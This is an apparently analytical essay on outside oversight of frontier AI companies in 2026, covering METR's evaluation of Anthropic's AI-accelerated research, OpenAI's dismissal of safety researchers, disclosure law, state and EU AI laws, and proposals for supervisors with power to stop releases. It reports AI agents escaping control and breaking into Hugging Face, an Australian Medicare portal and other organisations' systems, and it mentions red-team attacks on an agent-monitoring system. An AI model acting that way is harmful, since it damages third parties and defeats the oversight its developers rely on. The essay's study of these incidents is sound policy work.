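METR's largest investigation at Anthropic began before the embedded arrangement and had different terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

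METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, with a lot of uncertainty.

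Outsiders could not have worked this out from the models on sale. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and the estimate rose when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the company would work only about 1.8 times as fast. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate progress, and that the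 earlier period might have been unusually slow.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of what might slow progress. METR was allowed to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR acknowledged in its summary of the redactions that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

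Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) prints his full statement. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought getting the report was worth accepting them, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

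METR also disagreed with Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After reading the public report, a private version and other unpublished data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

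This does not prove that Anthropic deliberately misled anyone. Anthropic's statement compared the company's research with the same research done without AI, while METR's main estimate compares the growth in models' abilities with growth in an earlier period. METR also had data from September and October that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. But people who relied on the public report in August would have underestimated the speed-up, and they had no way to discover the mistake themselves.

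METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The risk report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in six months and kept its access, which makes it more believable when it agrees.

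### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, someone told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak thinks he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

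Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

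OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company did not specify further what the three had done.

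Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a valid concern and also share a document that the rules required him to keep private, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone who has annoyed it. To find out, an investigator would need to see the policy, what each of them shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel files private, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to judge what happened, as they were when the old board stayed silent in 2023.

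Whoever is right, if other employees don't know which conversations with METR were acceptable, it is safest for them to have fewer. An evaluator may then keep all of its formal access and still learn less, because records seldom show which document matters or what is missing. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

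Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Some evidence points against this. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The work may predate the dismissals, but OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing it afterwards.

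### What a prospectus has to reveal

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business, its finances and the main risks to investors. Buyers can sue the company if the prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one that the law requires, even if the mistake was innocent. The Supreme Court held in 1976, in TSC Industries v. Northway, that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. For an uncertain event, the court later told judges to consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

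These rules give companies a strong reason to be candid. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus disclosing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anyone could read the prospectus, not just potential investors. McCandlish had already promised an update on where Anthropic stood under that policy, so securities law may have affected only the timing.

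However, materiality depends on harm to investors. In the hypothetical $50 billion release, shareholders' expected loss from a disaster is only 0.1% of the company's value, less than its shares might move on an ordinary day. The far larger expected loss to outsiders does not count. The company's lawyers could decide that the test result behind the estimate was immaterial, or that a general warning about catastrophic accidents covered it. Such a warning may protect the company in court, but nobody could learn from it which model is dangerous or how likely an accident is.

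Warnings can also mislead. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' personal data, and did not tell the public for months. Shareholders sued its parent, Alphabet, for continuing to refer investors to warnings that described such problems only as possibilities. An appeals court let the main claims proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Google had settled with the users for $7.5 million. The shareholders had lost money when the share price fell, but most users could not show that the exposure had cost them anything.

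OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so it has not had to publish a prospectus. It can show confidential documents to the investors it chooses. After a listing, it would have to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. But that rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would not necessarily apply if an AI agent broke into someone else's computers.

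### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. Publishing a security weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Details of a successful training method are valuable property, and a rival that copies the method may be less careful with it. McCandlish's argument therefore has some merit. If METR is right that faster research is dangerous, publishing the cause of the speed-up could spread the danger.

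Sharing secrets with evaluators also carries risks. Both companies worry that an evaluator's staff might later take what they learned to a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The information outsiders need to judge a risk may also be what a company considers its most valuable secret, and the company usually decides which consideration matters more. Whether secrecy is justified depends on whom it is meant to keep out. The risk that rivals will copy a training method is not a reason to hide it from an inspector who has promised confidentiality. Nor does the need to hide a weakness from attackers justify hiding it from the owner of the vulnerable computers.

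OpenAI's conduct in Australia is hard to defend on this test. In June 2026, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the company did not tell the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could have warned officials privately as soon as it knew, even if it did not understand at once what its agent had done. A private warning would not have shown others how to get in, as publishing the details early might have. Until September, the government could not use OpenAI's knowledge to check what the agent had reached or to fix the vulnerability.

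Publishing can also help competitors be safer. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a compromise in which a company would record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it, who objected and what evidence they had. The public would see a summary with the name of the person who decided and whether anyone had objected. An outside supervisor would see everything, including the objectors' names. The company could withhold details from the summary for a stated reason and period, but could not conceal that a record existed. Publishing the summaries would give rivals almost no technical help, though managers might still write more guardedly if they expected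 to be named publicly after an accident.

### Checking without publishing

Confidential inspection has worked reasonably well on some questions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence on whether AI agents could escape control inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

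The November assessment ended differently, probably because of its subject. An evaluator can report that a monitoring system fails without explaining how to train a better model, but can hardly explain why research is speeding up without describing what makes it faster. Confidential inspection is therefore most needed for the questions that the public is least able to check.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators station examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company.

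Six people could still detect a widespread problem if they chose what to examine. Suppose a company has 200 incident reports and has wrongly labelled 20 serious ones as minor. An evaluator who reads 30 reports picked at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one report is mislabelled, the chance of finding it is 15%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a habit of playing down incidents than a single dangerous mistake, and they cannot find an incident that nobody wrote down.

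A bigger difference is that American bank regulators can order a bank to change its conduct, even though examiners keep most of their findings confidential. METR has no such power and can put pressure on Anthropic mainly by publishing, so every redaction weakens that pressure. If evaluators keep more of the evidence secret, someone who can read the full report needs the authority to act on it. Directors could do this for some problems, but they would be judging their own company.

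An internal audit department avoids most of the risk of leaks. Its staff check whether the company follows its own rules, and they report to a committee of directors rather than to the managers they examine. At OpenAI, auditors could compare engineers' incident logs with what the Safety and Security Committee received, and so find warnings that never reached it. But outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the results. Managers might also weaken the department by reassigning its staff.

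Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators that asked for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. METR also wants to interview staff in private. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but a confidential channel is useful even when no one has broken the law. If half of the warnings lost in the four-step example got through such a channel, the share reaching the directors would rise from 41% to about 70%.

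Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will come from people with a grudge. An evaluator or auditor who can see the original evidence can identify them without exposing the employee or the company's secrets. Employees would also need written rules in advance about what they may share and with whom. OpenAI considers its policies clear, but Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, says nobody told him which of his conversations had broken them.

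## Laws and proposals that would give outsiders a say

METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish a warning, but only the company can act on it. Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, argued in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (The Economist) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building effective regulation at once. They had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could become a model for others, and they wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI.

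This argument depends on the assumptions that OpenAI was the best case and that profit caused its failure. A company with better-prepared directors might have done better, and the law firm WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or finances had not prompted the dismissal. But Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, and employees with shares to sell did help defeat the board.

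Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman forthcoming and that OpenAI was a leader on safety. They may have been right, but readers again could not check the directors' claims. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, raises a different objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that AI companies need outside oversight but thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to provide it.

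After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) blamed a system that leaves safety decisions to the companies with the most to gain from moving fast. But California already had a law on frontier AI by then.

### What the law requires now

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

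A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

The company writes the framework, so a vague one is harder to break than a precise one. It could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

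*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to avoid both legislating too early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions while evidence is gathered for stricter laws later.

California's first AI safety law produced little evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents the law defines require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the break-in met the threshold. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred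 companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it no reason to look harder. OpenAI has said it realised what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants the state to require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing. That would partly fix the problem, though OpenAI would also benefit from imposing the same costs on its rivals.

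SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to fix the problem. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large companies must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. But the law does not list outside evaluators among the people employees may tell, so it would not protect the conversations with METR that Tomek Korbak believes OpenAI held against him.

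New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended act drops the ban. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

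New York has a stronger regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will be able to write detailed rules. The state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

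The European Union's AI Act covers more models and carries much larger fines. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The company must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents might not be covered.

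| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No special protection | General EU whistleblower rules |
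| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |

Neither American law lets a regulator stop a release. A company could publish a report describing a grave risk, sell the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of the gain from a release worth $50 billion. In Europe, a company with annual turnover of $80 billion could be fined $2.4 billion, which is serious but still under 5% of that gain.

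The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is the closest any of the three laws comes to letting outsiders stop one. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so it would normally act on a model that people were already using, and withdrawing the model from Europe would not keep it out of other countries.

### Suing after the event

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face for two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 to the public. CBS News' *California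 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The point about the industry is fair, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

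Bonta is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, too little to worry OpenAI. He also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Such an order could be stricter than anything in SB 53, but a judge would issue it only after the harm had occurred and lawyers had argued about it, perhaps for years.

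The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

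Unlike the public, the commission can subpoena internal documents and question executives under oath. But its legal powers work better against a dishonest company than a reckless one. A company that openly warns that its model might cause a disaster is not deceiving anyone, so the commission would have to show that the release was unfair. That means showing that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury which they could not reasonably avoid and which its benefits did not outweigh. A 0.1% chance of an enormous disaster is hard to describe as "likely", even when the expected harm is $100 billion.

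### Four proposals and one dangerous release

Suppose the directors want to refuse the hypothetical $50 billion release because of its 0.1% risk of disaster, but investors want the model sold. Investors might replace the directors, or managers might persuade them to give in. Four proposals would give outsiders a say in the decision.

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a supervisor inside each laboratory. Ball wants competing private regulators licensed by government. *Shared Code*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, suggests giving workers and the public votes or seats. Dario Amodei has raised the possibility of joint governance by several democracies.

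| Proposal | Who decides | What they know | What they can do about the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | An independent team inside the company | Nearly everything employees know | Stop it |
| Licensed private regulator | A body the company chooses | What its annual audits and monitoring reveal | Withdraw the company's protection from some lawsuits |
| Workers and the public | Employees, or a council of citizens and experts | Workers know part of the evidence; citizens know what someone tells them | Vote on it, or stop it if they hold a special share |
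| Joint governance | Several elected governments | Whatever companies must disclose, plus their own intelligence | Stop it, if they agree |

#### A supervisor with power to stop the release

*Who Can Say No?* describes a supervisor that would have the access Anthropic has given METR, plus independent funding and authority to act. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so none could punish its supervisor by cutting off money. The supervisor would take a concern to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, someone the company could not dismiss could stop a release, a very large training run, or the use of agents outside a test environment.

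In the hypothetical case, the supervisor would see the same tests as the directors and could block the sale even if the directors gave in. It would also help directors who wanted to refuse, because they could tell investors that replacing the board would change nothing. But a supervisor that can only block sales cannot help investors whose directors are too cautious. It also has its own reason to be cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but would seldom notice the benefits of a safe model it had blocked.

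The proposal starts with a contract instead of a law, as some American bank supervision did. Until the government took over, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house, which inspected any member rumoured to be in trouble and could expel it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move its work abroad, so they regard a contract as a way to gain experience until legislators pass a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

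#### Private regulators with a government licence

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit AI companies every year. Companies could choose whether to join. A certified company could not be sued for injuries that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and attacked someone else.

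Ball prefers this to ordinary lawsuits for two main reasons. AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker cannot sensibly pay for every crime committed with it. Lawsuits would also leave the first real safety standards to judges and juries with no special knowledge, who would write them one accident at a time.

Companies could choose their regulator, so they might all pick the most lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that lets a company cause serious harm, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax regulator. However, the commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially on a regulator that had certified most of the industry.

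A regulator that disapproved of the release could withdraw the company's certificate, but the company could still sell the model. The threat of lawsuits would matter if the danger were thousands of moderate frauds. It would add almost no deterrence in the hypothetical case, because the disaster would wipe out the company anyway. Ball's plan therefore works best for harms that a company could survive and pay for.

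#### Workers and the public

The Collective Intelligence Project points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes, and to German companies, where workers elect some of the directors. A council of experts and rotating members of the public could also hold a board seat or have a contract with the company. A golden share would let an outside organisation block specific breaches of the company's mission.

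Employees know more about the model than almost anyone else, but those who own shares stand to gain from selling it. At OpenAI in 2023, about 700 of 770 employees backed the chief executive against the board. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that workers may lack the information to decide well and cannot be relied on to serve the public when large rewards are at stake. Extending voting rights to support staff and contractors with no equity would weaken that conflict of interest, though they would usually know less about the model's tests.

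A citizens' council represents people who would bear the risk. If it held one seat on a board of seven, its vote would decide the outcome only when the other six directors split evenly. The seat might still be valuable because its holder would see the board's papers and could object before a decision. The other directors would have to trust that person with secrets about dangerous capabilities, and the council could not discuss those secrets with the public it represented.

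A golden share would give outsiders more power, since its holder could stop the release however the directors voted. But someone would have to choose the holder, and if nobody could remove it, the final say over the release would pass from one insulated body to another.

#### Several democracies together

Amodei has not published a detailed plan for the joint governance he favours. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of AI companies, notes that he expects joint governance to take years but thinks very powerful AI could arrive next year. It also argues that a democratic process would begin by asking voters whether they want the technology at all. Amodei's proposal instead assumes companies will build it and governments will then help supervise it.

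A joint body would need a voting rule, and the choice of rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments each recognise a dangerous release 70% of the time, wrongly object to a harmless one 10% of the time, and judge independently.

| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Harmless releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government can stop a release | 99.8% | 41% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 84% | 0.9% |
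| All five must agree | 17% | 0.001% |

A majority rule looks best on these invented figures. Real governments would do worse, because they would rely on much of the same evidence from the company and often make the same mistake. The government of the company's home country would also collect most of the taxes from the release and might want the model for its army.

Ball thinks there is currently no path to international control, because the United States and China are rivals and international institutions are weakening. He also doubts that anyone could enforce limits on AI without watching how people everywhere use it. Amodei's idea involves only democracies, so it needs less agreement than a global treaty but would not bind China.

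### Who has the expertise, and whose side are they on?

All four proposals need people who can understand a frontier model's tests, and most of those people work for AI companies, used to, or may want to. *Trust but Verify* shows how small this group is. Its list of 18 writers and advisers notes that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, Ball to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California office that receives companies' incident reports. A regulator's staff who hope for a job at an AI company have a reason not to anger it. These moves do not show that anyone's advice was biased, however, and Ball wrote his own proposal before he joined OpenAI.

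Ball suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many can come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards. *Who Can Say No?* adds fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may work for the laboratory. These rules would help reduce bias but worsen the shortage of experts. Higher public salaries would ease both problems, though no government is likely to match what a frontier developer pays in shares.

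Even experts with strong legal powers may fail to use them. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act and that someone else review them. This would expose a timid supervisor only if the reviewer also understood the evidence.

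### Would outside control cost too much time?

Companies and their investors worry that outsiders will delay safe models. The cost depends on how often a supervisor is wrong. Suppose it reviews 100 releases worth $50 billion each, five of which carry the 0.1% risk of disaster. It stops four of those five and mistakenly delays 10% of the other 95 by six weeks.

Stopping the four dangerous releases spares society an expected net loss of $206 billion. If each mistaken delay costs $1 billion, roughly what Anthropic might lose if a new model arrived six weeks late, the mistaken delays cost $9.5 billion in total. The supervisor does more harm than good only if a mistaken delay costs more than about $22 billion. That could happen if the delay held up an important medical discovery, or if a six-week review took two years. A firm deadline for decisions would therefore matter almost as much as the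 power to stop a release.

Delay can also help a foreign rival. Ball writes that "every month matters" in the competition with China, and that one bad court ruling could delay the American industry by far more than a month. If a careful company has to wait and a less careful one takes the lead, the world may be less safe and the careful company may earn less.

However, a company can't always justify releasing a model by claiming that a rival will release a similar one anyway. If the danger is that the model would teach terrorists to make a weapon, a second release may add little, because they need only one. But when a model itself might escape control, two separate models with a 0.1% risk each carry nearly twice the risk of one. A company that uses its rivals as an excuse should therefore have to say which kind of danger it means.

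Governments may also be too slow to protect anyone. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outsiders checking it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. KTVU notes that they did not see the pact as a substitute for laws. A company could leave such a pact as easily as it could leave the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

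### What the government did to Anthropic

Governments with power over AI companies may use it for their own purposes. The clearest test so far began as a dispute over Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to cooperate or to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

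Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally uses against suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and said military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. The company sued in March.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that Anthropic's unelected founders shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because voters elect a president to command the armed forces. That argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to cut a company off from customers who have no dispute with it.

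Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, made much the same distinction on 26 March. She noted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, but found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which would violate the First Amendment. She temporarily blocked the measures. On 8 April, however, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were preliminary.

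The case partly supports both sides of the argument about public control. A court restrained the president within a month, faster than anyone could remove a self-selecting board. But Anthropic, which could afford the best lawyers, did not get complete protection and had to reassure its customers in the meantime. The government was also trying to remove limits on how it could use AI, so a state with more control might not always choose more caution.

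With the power to approve releases, officials could have delayed Anthropic's next model until the company dropped its restrictions, without announcing any punishment. Courts find it harder to detect retaliation in a slow review than in a public order. The FTC's inquiry covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which makes it less likely to be a reprisal, but a company that has recently fought the White House may not feel sure of that.

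Several safeguards would make this abuse harder. A law could specify in advance the grounds for stopping a release, require a decision within a fixed time, and let the company appeal quickly to a court that can see the secret evidence. It could also exclude the military and other agencies that buy AI from the decision. Joint control would protect a company from one hostile government if at least three of five governments had to agree to stop a release. If any one government could stop a release alone, each could demand something in return for its consent.
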